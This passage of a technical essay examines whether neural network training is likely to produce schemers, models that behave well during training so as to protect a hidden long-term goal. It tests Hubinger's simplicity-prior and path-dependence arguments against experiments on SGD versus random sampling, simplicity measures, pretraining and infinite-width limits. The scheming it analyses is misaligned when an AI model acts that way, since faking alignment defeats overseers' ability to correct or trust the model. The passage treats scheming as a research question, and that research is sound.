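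Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, found that Bayesian sampling did slightly better than SGD. The size of the training set may be one reason. They used 10,000 images, while Peleg and Hein used 16, and they report that the two methods agree more closely as the training set grows. The studies also differed in what they counted as fitting the data. Peleg and Hein accepted any randomly sampled network whose outputs were on the right side of zero. In the main experiment of Mingard and colleagues, the Bayesian calculation favoured outputs very close to +1 or −1, which is much stricter and probably rules out many poor networks that Peleg and Hein would have accepted. The stricter standard can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD still did better when they stopped it early and compared networks with similar loss.

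Random guessing can't produce a language model from scratch, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that it works surprisingly well after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added small random changes to all the weights of each copy, and tested each one on a task such as mathematics or programming. They kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods for the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers, and voting with 50 models takes 50 times as much computation whenever someone uses the system.

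Larger models had more good versions nearby. Around small or untrained models, good versions were so rare that, according to Gan and Isola, finding one takes something like gradient descent. They reproduced the pattern in a toy network that predicts the next point on a curve. When they pretrained it on many kinds of curve, random changes to the weights produced many different plausible continuations, some of them right. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect.

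This partly supports the lottery picture, since the choice of search method mattered little in the later stage. But the lottery now draws from networks near one that gradient descent produced, whereas Hubinger's prior covers all possible networks. If the result of the last stage of training depends mostly on which networks lie near the pretrained weights, then the description length of a schemer matters less than how far the pretrained model is from being one.

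Removing gradients also doesn't remove the bias of the search. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (November 2026) compares versions of the language model RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training method estimates the slope of the loss by changing the weights slightly and measuring the loss. Some runs limited how much any single example could affect a step. Those runs ended in a different region of weight space, with a higher loss on new examples but more correct answers. The runs also used different step sizes, so the limit may not explain all of the difference.

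### Whether separate runs end in the same place

Path dependence is the effect of the training route on the final network. Differences between training runs show path dependence only if they are larger than random sampling would produce, or if something early in a run predicts how it ends. Two draws from the Bayesian lottery can also differ, even though they involve no route. In the earlier example with 1,024 functions of 20 bits, no function had more than a 44% chance of being drawn, so separate draws would usually disagree.

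How often runs find the same function also depends on how many test images we compare them on. Mingard and colleagues used 100 images and found that most runs ended with one of a few tens of functions. If every network got the same 95 images right and guessed at random on the other five, there would be 2^5 = 32 functions. With 200 similar images there would be about a thousand, and with 10,000 there would be 2^500, so two runs would almost never match exactly, even though they would still agree on at least 95% of the images.

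The clearest case of convergence is the small network from the first section, which learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorized and only later switched to a general method, a change researchers call grokking. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so we can check the network's answer for every pair. Every run that finds the general method computes the same function.

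The method works by turning numbers into angles. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. To add a and b, the network turns the hand by a and then by b, and the remainder takes care of itself because the hand goes round. It can also turn k hours for each unit, where k is any whole number from 1 to 56. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is exactly 1 for the right answer and less for every other. With a single k, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so networks combine several values of k to make the right one stand out. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues took apart in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) used five. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five values from 56, and all of them give the same answers.

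Runs can differ even more than this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) found that small changes to the settings or starting weights led networks to learn a different algorithm for the same sums. One algorithm adds the angles of two points on a circle, while the other works from the midpoint between them. Some networks used both at once.

So modular addition shows that training can converge on the same behaviour without converging on the same mechanism. The mechanism hardly matters for addition, but it is central to scheming, because a schemer and an aligned network behave well for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different behaviour only in situations that training didn't cover.

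An older experiment on a language model is closer to that situation. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took one pretrained model, BERT, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

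A network can do well on the ordinary sentences by assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. Training only weakly favored a better rule, so tiny differences between runs determined how much each network relied on this shortcut. Nobody has calculated what Bayesian sampling would do here, so we can't say how much of the spread comes from path dependence rather than ordinary randomness. Either way, someone who tested a single run, or tested all 100 only on ordinary sentences, would have learned little about the next run.

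Pretraining looks more stable in more recent evidence. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size generally developed in very similar ways, apart from a few outliers. But the BERT runs also had nearly identical average scores, and they differed only on sentences chosen to separate two rules. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't rule out the kind of difference that matters for scheming.

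Some parts of the training process also affect the result more than others. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that already fit the data, the results were no different from those of ordinary training. But the size of the starting weights changed accuracy by 13 percentage points. Mingard and colleagues also compared different batch sizes, the number of examples that each training step uses. With one variant of SGD, the average error was 1.1% with 32 examples per step and 2.7% with 512, and making the steps four times larger removed part of the difference. Whether training is path-dependent therefore varies with what we change and what we measure.

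### Why the search succeeds at all

Zach Furman's 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning favours simple programs, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does, but finds them by gradient descent in a reasonable amount of time. Grokking is a good example.

The hypothesis doesn't explain why gradient descent should be any good at finding programs. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Changing a program a little at a time doesn't usually help, because a program with one wrong instruction often works no better than one with fifty.

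The search becomes much easier if a program has parts that are useful separately. Suppose the 100 bits consist of four parts of 25 bits, and getting each part right lowers the loss whether or not the others are right. We could then search for one part at a time, which takes at most 4 × 2^25 tests, or about 134 million. In multi-digit addition, for example, getting the last digit right is useful even before the network can carry. Many tasks that people care about may have this structure, but the parity problem from the previous section doesn't.

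If this is why deep learning works, the simplicity prior leaves out how easily gradient descent can find a program. Two programs of 100 bits have the same weight in the prior, but training might find one quickly and never find the other. A prior that described real training would have to give extra weight to programs that gradient descent can assemble from useful parts, and nobody knows how to write down such a prior. Under Furman's hypothesis, training still favours compact algorithms, but the hypothesis gives no reason to think that training will find the most compact one.

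### What depends on the route

Some conclusions of the idealized model hold fairly well under gradient descent. Gradient descent and random sampling both strongly favour a tiny fraction of the functions that fit the data, and they favour mostly the same ones when the labels are clean and the data plentiful. This is some evidence that a very large difference in prior probability between two solutions will affect which one training produces, provided that gradient descent can reach both.

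The near-certainty in Hubinger's argument isn't justified, because it depends on SGD following the prior among networks that behave identically, and none of these experiments tested that. By Earman's rule, we can't yet call the schemer's advantage genuine, although nobody has shown that it disappears.

Hubinger's other argument assumes high path dependence and doesn't rely on the lottery. It starts with a network whose goal works fairly well in training but isn't quite what the designers want. The network then comes to understand how training works. Gradient descent could correct the goal a little at a time, with a smaller gain at each step. Or it could make the network care about the long term, so that it behaves well to protect the goal it already has. Hubinger thinks the second change would bring nearly all of the improvement at once, so training would tend towards it.

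This argument depends on the order in which a network learns things. If a network learned to aim at what its designers want before it understood training or could plan far ahead, its behaviour would already be good and there would be little left to gain from scheming. Random sampling has no order, so we can't infer from results about the prior which comes first.

The order might not be final either. If an aligned network and a schemer have exactly the same loss, replacing one with the other wouldn't improve the fit to the data. But the network that grokked also had almost no loss left when it switched to the general method, so something besides the fit, probably the penalty on large weights, favoured the switch. The same pressure might slowly turn a schemer into an aligned network, or the reverse, depending on which can reach that loss with smaller weights.

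## Replacing ideal complexity with the simplicity networks favour

After random sampling, the model's second big idealization is the simplicity prior, in which each extra bit in a network's shortest description halves the network's probability. Hubinger and Belrose agree that real networks favour simple solutions in some sense. But "simple" has many senses, and the argument for scheming depends on networks favouring one in which schemers are simpler than aligned networks.

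### The language can decide the ranking

A description length depends on a programming language. People who use the simplicity prior often reply with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that for every object x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we write an interpreter in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in V makes it a program in U, so the shortest description in U is longer than the shortest in V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. This length depends on the two languages but not on x.

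For long objects, this makes the choice of language unimportant. If a film takes ten billion bits to describe and c is 20,000, the two languages agree to within 0.0002%. But goals may be short, and the prior depends on the difference in bits between two goals, however small a proportion of the total it is. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Language | Goal A | Goal B | Favoured goal |
|---|---|---|---|
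| First | 40 bits | 55 bits | A, by 32,768 to 1 |
| Second | 45 bits | 35 bits | B, by 1,024 to 1 |

The languages differ by 5 bits on A and 20 bits on B, which is consistent with the theorem whenever c is at least 20. Changing the language can lengthen one description by c and shorten the other by c, so a ranking is guaranteed to hold in both languages only if the gap is more than 2c. In the earlier worked case, a schemer's goal took 50 bits and a pointer to the real objective took 300. With that gap of 250 bits, the ranking is guaranteed only if c is below 125 bits, or about 16 characters of text, and interpreters for practical languages are far longer than that.

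Arguably, we don't have to choose a programming language to measure complexity, because the network provides one, with its architecture as the interpreter and its weights as the program. We can then define a function's complexity by how often networks with random weights compute it. If one in 1,024 does, the function's complexity is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10.

This removes the arbitrary choice, but we then have to measure how simple a goal is for a network, rather than guess from how short it is in English or Python. *Solomonoff induction*, a philosophical paper from 2026, makes a related point about research on networks, arguing that even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective standard of simplicity, any predictor we can actually run must correspond to some computable description length instead.

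To avoid the circularity Carlsmith warned about, researchers also have to measure a function's simplicity in an independent way and then check whether that measure predicts how often random networks compute the function.

### A bound that works in one direction

The best-known theoretical result about this comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They studied processes that turn a random input into an output, such as the folding of an RNA sequence into a shape, and derived the bound

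P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

For a network, the input is a random setting of the weights and the output is the function f that the network computes. K is an approximate complexity, such as the size of a compressed file. The constants a and b depend on the process, and according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers can fit them from a small sample and often predict them without one. (Some papers write +b, which only changes the sign of the constant.)

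A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose one in every 1,024 random networks computes a certain function. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, so we could list them all and give each a 10-bit number. A program could then produce our function by simulating the architecture, making the list and picking out the function by its number. Common functions therefore have to be simple, because describing one takes at most about 10 bits more than describing the architecture and the procedure.

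The bound allows simple functions to be rare. A function might have a short program but be very hard to express in a network's weights. An extreme example is a broken network whose output is stuck at "no". It satisfies the bound, but it always computes the same very simple function and no others, however simple.

In Solomonoff's theory, where the random inputs are programs for a general-purpose computer, complex outputs are improbable and simple outputs are probable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) points out that the bound for other processes guarantees only that complex outputs are improbable. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that many simple outputs do have low probabilities, which makes the bound less useful for prediction.

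Dingle and colleagues describe the bound as tight for most inputs, but most simple functions could still be far below it. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0, so that a 20-bit output has a probability of at most about one in a million. There are at most about a million such outputs. If 99% of them were a thousand times rarer than the bound allows, together they would come up in fewer than one draw in a thousand. Someone who drew random networks would therefore mostly see functions near the bound.

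The argument for scheming infers that schemers are likely from the claim that their goals are short. That inference needs a lower bound on the schemer's probability, but the bound we have is an upper one. In the worked case, leaving out the parts that all the networks share, the schemer's probability would be at most 2^(−50) and the pointer network's at most 2^(−300). The schemer's real probability might still be 2^(−400), so we can't use the bound to determine which network is more likely.

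Some optimistic arguments also depend on short programs being common, which the bound does not show. For example, someone might argue that training will probably produce an aligned network because a network that understands people needs only a short pointer to what they want. The claim that real networks would inherit the malign universal prior depends on the same assumption. The bound does support the claim that training rarely produces a network that memorizes a long list, since such a function is complex.

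People easily move from the bound to its converse, that simple functions have high prior probability. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that simple target functions have comparatively large prior probabilities, so a random search might need only a few tries to fit the data. This may be true of many ordinary tasks, but the bound alone does not show it.

Several papers attempt to supply the missing direction, including *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, with its reasoning about unused bits discussed earlier. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects similar ideas to a bound on the prediction errors of Bayesian learning on networks, and this bound also covers inputs unlike the training data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

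If such results hold for the networks engineers use, a function that a short program can compute would occupy at least some minimum share of the weight space, after allowing for the overhead of translating the program into weights. That overhead raises the same problem as c, because it could easily be larger than the difference in complexity between two goals. A result about the smallest weights that fit the data also doesn't show that training will find them, as we saw with parities.

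### Counting the functions of small networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the idea on a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function gives a yes or no for each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

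They measured simplicity by Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, which is based on a file compression method. The method goes through each function's list of outputs and counts the new chunks it adds to a dictionary, so a repetitive list gets a low score. All the common functions had low scores. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the r-th function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10^(−39) if all functions were equally likely. If this pattern continues down the whole ranking, the probabilities vary by a factor of about 10^39, although ten billion draws can reveal only the most common functions.

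The theory didn't guarantee this result, because, as Valle Pérez and colleagues note, the bound describes a process's bias if there is one but doesn't prove that there is. Their experiment couldn't show that the bias is why networks generalize, because they had no way to weaken it much and see what happened.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the yes-or-no experiments described earlier, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units. The size of the random weights affects how these networks behave. When the weights are small, similar inputs produce similar outputs, which is called the ordered regime. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which is called the chaotic regime.

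Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8 and again measured LZ complexity. At 1 (the ordered regime), random networks had the even spread of complexity described earlier. At 8 (the chaotic regime), they were almost always complex. The researchers then trained networks from both starting points, with a thousand runs for each target function. Networks from the ordered regime usually found a function simpler than the target, while those from the chaotic regime usually found a more complex one. The chaotic networks also made many more mistakes on unseen inputs when the target was simple.

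This is good evidence that the bias affects generalization, because changing the bias changed how well the networks generalized. Peleg and Hein found that the size of the starting weights can also affect gradient descent directly. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks fairly well without simulating gradient descent, using only the prior and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They saw a similar pattern in larger networks that classified small images, where they measured complexity by the density of boundaries between categories.

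Even in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. This didn't make up for how few simple functions there are, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. If a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), where K is its complexity in bits, an α of 1 cancels out this growth, as before. If α is 0.9, functions of 120 bits are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of 20 bits. If α is 0.5, they are about a million billion times as likely.

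So a weaker simplicity bias doesn't necessarily make scheming less likely. It does reduce the advantage of a single schemer with a 50-bit goal over a network with a 300-bit pointer, from 2^250 to 2^125 if α falls from 1 to 0.5. But Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope involved 2^400 possible schemers, each with a 450-bit goal. Their combined advantage is

2^400 × 2^(−450α) / 2^(−300α) = 2^(400 − 150α)

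which rises from 2^250 to 2^325. With a weaker bias, the number of possible goals matters more. However, the networks with a weak bias in these experiments also generalized badly, so successful networks probably aren't like this.

### How the architecture changes the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce the bias towards simplicity. They sampled random networks with two numerical inputs, calculated their outputs on a grid of points and displayed them as greyscale images. They scored each image by its amount of fine detail (its Fourier frequencies), the order of the polynomials needed to describe it and its LZ complexity. The three scores mostly agreed.

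Almost all random networks with ReLU units, a common type that turns negative numbers into zero, produced simple pictures. Adding layers or increasing the weights barely changed this. With tanh or sine units, both changes made the pictures much more complex. Two other common components also favoured simplicity: residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as language models do in their attention layers, favoured complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like static, and it was practically useless after training.

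GPT-2, an early language model, showed similar effects. With random weights, it produced sequences of 100 tokens that were relatively easy to compress, and changing the type of unit made them easier or harder to compress.

In one experiment by Teney and colleagues, each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the right answer. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour, which is the simpler rule. When the researchers adjusted the networks' units to favour moderately complex functions, the networks relied more on the digit. So the architecture can affect which of two rules a network learns from the same data, although recognizing a digit is very different from having a goal.

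Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, that engineers don't always want simplicity. They had an algorithm design new types of unit for more than 20 datasets, and measured complexity by total variation, which is how much a network's output rises and falls as the input moves from one training example to another. ReLU was already close to the best choice for sorting images into categories. The new units did better at predicting numbers and on many tabular datasets, where they generally produced more complex functions. Even for the same digits, the best bias could depend on whether the network had to choose a category or output the digit as a number.

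Teney, Jiang and colleagues then did something similar with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). Their redesigned transformers learned some tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, two to three times as fast as the standard design. But most of these gains didn't carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard one. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better.

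Copying has an extremely short program, which just repeats the input. In one test, a standard transformer trained to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. It didn't learn the general rule for copying, even though that rule fits the training data perfectly. The bias towards simple functions can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes how researchers used transformers' extreme preference for simple functions to construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn the right rule.

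### An exact result and a warning about measures

In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink derives the bias for an idealized machine in which each node computes a random yes-or-no function of all k nodes in the layer below. With two inputs and one intermediate layer, there are 4,096 ways to assign functions to the nodes, but the whole machine can compute only 16 functions. If these were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. Instead, "always yes" has a probability of 16.6%, "yes if both inputs are on" has 5.3%, and "yes if exactly one input is on" has 4.1%.

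Fink derives the exact probabilities for any number of inputs and layers, and checks them by computer for two, three and four inputs. Graphs for four, six and eight inputs show that as the machine gets deeper, the probability of a function comes close to halving with each extra bit of complexity, except for the two constant functions, which always give the same answer. The halving rule is approximate because it treats some slightly unequal numbers as equal. If the machine has many more than about 2^k layers, the two constant functions take almost all the probability.

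This apparent proof of the simplicity prior depends on Fink's measure of complexity, which considers only how many of the possible inputs get the answer "yes". An earlier study, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), found that random neural networks have a related bias towards functions that give the same answer for most inputs.

In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) uses another measure of complexity, the length of the shortest formula that expresses a function by joining terms with "or", where each term joins conditions with "and", as in "(1 is on and 3 is off) or 2 is on". In a simplified type of network, functions with short formulas were exponentially more likely. The network could learn these functions but not ones that needed long formulas.

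These measures can disagree completely, even about functions of seven inputs:

| When the answer is "yes" | Shortest program | Terms in shortest formula | Inputs that would flip the answer, on average | Fink's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Very short | 0 | 0 | 7 bits |
| All seven inputs are on | Very short | 1 | 0.1 | 14 bits |
| The first input is on | Very short | 1 | 1 | 131 bits |
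| Most inputs are on | Very short | 35 | 2.2 | 131 bits |
| An odd number of inputs are on | Very short | 64 | 7 | 131 bits |
| No pattern | About 128 bits | Dozens | About 3.5 | About 131 bits |

The first five functions all have very short programs in an ordinary programming language. But the odd-number rule (a parity) is as complex as a function of seven inputs can be when complexity is measured by formula length. It is also more sensitive to its inputs than a random list of answers, which is consistent with parities being hard to learn by gradient descent.

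About 2.4 × 10^37 functions have 64 "yes" answers, and Fink's machine gives copying the first input exactly the same probability as any particular patternless function among them. So even a machine with a provable simplicity bias can give a very simple function a tiny probability. Real networks easily learn to copy one of a fixed set of inputs, so Fink's machine is a poor model of them in this respect. But it shows that we need to know which measure of simplicity a result uses before we apply the result to goals.

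### From lists of answers to goals

All of these experiments concern either small networks or simple properties of the outputs of larger ones. We can list all 128 answers of a network with seven binary inputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that measures based on compression or description length are very general in principle but difficult to apply to neural networks.

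A larger experiment of the same kind still wouldn't measure goals, because a schemer's answers to ordinary inputs would compress just as well as an aligned network's. The schemer might score as more complex on other measures, because its behaviour could change completely when a small change in the input reveals an opportunity. Total variation would count that switch as complexity, though a program might need only a few bits for it. But evidence of an opportunity might build up gradually inside a large network, so we can't be confident that the schemer would score as more complex.

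Mingard and colleagues also acknowledge that their results have limited scope. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the simplicity bias of random networks. Even if small networks sampled at random gave us the right measure of simplicity, large trained ones might favour something else.

### What pretraining does to the cost of a goal

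Carlsmith used the example of wabi-sabi to suggest that someone who already understands a concept needs little more to pursue it. Pretraining gives a network many concepts, so the relevant measure of a goal's complexity is the length of its description given the pretrained weights. That description could be far shorter than one written from scratch.

For example, suppose that "do what these people want" takes 5,000 bits to specify from scratch and "make as much hydrogen as possible" takes 50. Suppose also that a pretrained network gives shorter labels to the concepts it uses more often, as file compression does with common words. A concept it uses once in every 1,000 cases would take about 10 bits, and one it uses once in a million would take about 20. If it uses the concept of what these people want at the first rate and the concept of hydrogen at the second, doing what they want would now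 take about 10 fewer bits to specify than making hydrogen, instead of 4,950 more.

These numbers are invented, and frequency might be a poor guide to simplicity. A network could constantly use a concept to predict text without being able to turn it easily into a goal. Pretraining text also contains many people who hide their intentions, so pretraining might make scheming simpler to represent as well. Like two programming languages, two models pretrained on different text might rank the same goals differently by simplicity.

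Pretraining also weakens the case for using the bound. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists conditions under which researchers expect a simplicity bias. One is that the process that turns inputs into outputs is simple, because a complex process could make complex outputs common. A randomly initialized network meets this condition, since a short program can describe its architecture. But if we start from a pretrained model and make random changes, the process includes billions of weights that encode information about the world. A goal that would take a very long description without those weights could then be common.

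To find out what goals cost in such a model, we would have to measure how much information training must add to produce each one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure that might help. It was designed to distinguish training that brings out an ability a model already has from training that teaches a new one, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Show the model each training example before training on it, and record how many bits it would need to encode the right answer, given its predictions.
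2. Add up these bits over all the examples.
3. Subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same answers.

The information a model absorbs from the examples is the total number of bits used to encode them during training, minus the number used when the final model encodes them all. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and each takes 3 bits until the model learns the goal and 1 bit afterwards. The final model then encodes them all in 1,000 bits. If the model learns one goal after 20 examples, the total during training is 1,040 bits, so it absorbs 40 bits in learning that goal. If it learns another goal after 200 examples, it absorbs 400 bits.

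As suggested earlier, researchers could then train fresh copies of the model on examples that fit both goals and check which one the copies learn. If the simplicity prior is right, the copies should favour the goal that takes fewer bits to specify, and each extra bit of difference should double the odds. If the odds grow more slowly, the experiment would give an estimate of α for goals. Repeating it with several pretrained models would show how much the "language" matters. Fine-tuning experiments that compare simple solutions with narrower ones are a step towards this test.

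The complexity of scheming would be harder to measure than that of most goals. A schemer behaves differently from an aligned network only when it detects an opportunity to scheme, so the experimenters would have to write examples of what it does then. A model could learn to imitate those examples without acquiring any long-term goal, and the experiment would then measure the complexity of the imitation.

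## Using results about infinitely wide networks

Much of the theory that connects training with random sampling concerns networks with infinitely wide layers. The width of a layer is the number of units (artificial neurons) in it, and real layers have hundreds or thousands. The equations for networks of this size are usually too hard to solve, but many become simple as the width grows without bound. Mingard and colleagues used a result of this kind to estimate their Bayesian probabilities. Whether such a result still holds at ordinary width depends on which property of the network we are studying.

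### When an infinite system can stand in for a large one

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, points out that taking a limit can produce either an approximation or an idealization. An approximation uses the value that a property approaches as a system gets bigger, which Norton calls the limit property. For an idealization, we imagine a second, infinite system, the limit system, and ask what properties it has. The infinite system is a good guide to large finite ones only if its properties agree with the limit properties.

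Norton's examples start with a sphere of radius 1. Suppose we cut it in half and insert a cylinder of length a, which makes a capsule. Its ratio of surface area to volume is

(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3)

which approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it can stand in for a long capsule.

Now suppose we stretch the sphere in one direction instead, so that it becomes an ellipsoid a times as long as it is wide. When a is large, its surface area is close to π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio approaches

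π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36

But the ellipsoid also turns into an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further wouldn't remove the error. This is because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it gets, while the rounded ends of a long capsule are a negligible part of it.

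Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, give the more practical example of a staircase that rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre. It needs two metres of carpet, however many steps it has. With infinitely many steps it would be a straight slope, which needs only 1.41 metres. They add that even when the limits agree, the real system has to be close enough to the limit. A capsule with a = 1 has a ratio of 2.57, so the infinite cylinder describes it badly.

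Norton thinks scientists who take a badly behaved limit have only an approximation, with no infinite system behind it. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, defends some of these limits as a way of dropping factors that make no difference. His example is the infinite population, which biologists assume in order to ignore genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes get passed on. Suppose we expect 60% of the next generation to carry some gene variant. If each individual's genes are an independent draw, the actual share will typically miss this by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, and by 1.5 in a population of 1,000. The share isn't well defined in an infinite population, but biologists can still work out what happens as the population grows and use the rule this approaches, which has no drift.

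Population geneticists sometimes assume an infinite population, which removes drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. This is legitimate only if drift doesn't matter for the question. For example, a new mutation starts with one carrier. If it is neither useful nor harmful, a simple model gives it about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. A model without drift can't explain that. Before using a result about infinitely wide networks, we therefore have to ask what infinite width removes and whether it matters for our question.

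### Random networks and fixed kernels

Consider a network with one layer of n units between its input x and its output:

f(x) = (1/√n) [v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x)]

The u's and v's are the weights, and φ is a fixed function such as ReLU. Before training, the weights are random and independent, so the output is a sum of n independent random contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum follows a bell curve more closely as n grows. Dividing by √n keeps the width of the bell curve constant.

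The outputs for several inputs also follow a joint bell curve. A random function with this property for every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. If the average output is zero, the process depends only on its covariance, or kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs tend to agree:

K(x, x′) = the average of φ(u·x) φ(u·x′) over random u

This assumes the v's have variance 1. Radford Neal found this result for a single layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks.

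Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens during training. Changing the weights to correct the output for one input also changes the outputs for others. The tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a correction at x′ affects x. In an ordinary network Θ changes as training goes on, but under the scaling above it stays fixed as the width goes to infinity. A training step on an example x₁ with the right answer y₁, using squared error and a step size η, then changes the output for every x as follows:

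new f(x) = f(x) − η Θ(x, x₁) [f(x₁) − y₁]

The network has become a kernel method. It spreads each correction to other inputs according to a measure of similarity that training never alters.

A small example shows why this makes Bayesian sampling nearly exact. Suppose we train only the v's, in which case Θ equals K. Let K be 1 between an input and itself and 0.8 between x and x₁, and let the right answer at x₁ be 1. Every step moves the output at x by 0.8 times as much as the output at x₁. If the network starts as the random function f₀ and we train until it gets x₁ right, it ends with

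f(x) = f₀(x) + 0.8 [1 − f₀(x₁)]

Over many random starts, this output has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Bayesian sampling instead draws random networks and keeps those that already output 1 at x₁. By the standard formulas for normal distributions, their outputs at x have the same average and standard deviation. Training, which corrects a random function, therefore gives the same distribution as Bayesian sampling, which selects random functions that need no correction. This remains true with more training examples.

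If we train every layer, Θ differs from K and the match is no longer exact. The trained outputs still form a Gaussian process, as *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) explains. According to *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019), the average prediction over random starts is what Bayesian inference would give with the modified kernel. So in this limit, replacing gradient descent with random sampling is almost harmless.

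### What the kernel limit removes

The features of a network are the activities of its hidden units, which together form its internal description of an input. Under the scaling above, a fixed number of training steps changes each unit's activity by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which is about 3% for a width of 1,024 and 0.1% for a width of a million. In the limit, training doesn't change how any individual unit responds. The output can still change, because each of the n units shifts by about 1/√n and has an influence of about 1/√n on the output, so their combined effect doesn't shrink as n grows.

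*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) shows that pretraining an infinitely wide network whose features stay fixed during training makes no difference once its last layer is replaced and it is trained on a new task, even if the new training adjusts every layer. When such networks were trained to represent words, their representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while a limit that allows features to change separated the cities from the states. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) notes that infinite networks under Bayesian sampling also can't learn representations, because their kernel is fixed.

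*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that the kernel limit is useless for studying features. It argues that tiny changes in many units add up to a significant effect, which Jacot and colleagues had also noticed, and it proposes a way to recover features from those changes. This shows that training can leave information in the weights that we would miss by looking at one unit at a time. It is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem, which concerns whether the activities themselves change.

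The kernel limit passes Norton's test because, under this scaling, the change in features shrinks towards zero as the width grows and is zero in the infinite network. But a real network has a definite width, and we can widen it in more than one way, just as we can stretch a sphere into a capsule or an ellipsoid. If we divide the output by n instead of √n and make the training steps larger to compensate, the features still change during training however wide the network gets. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls this the feature-learning regime.

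| | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n, with larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training, in the limit | A random draw from a Gaussian process | Zero for every input |
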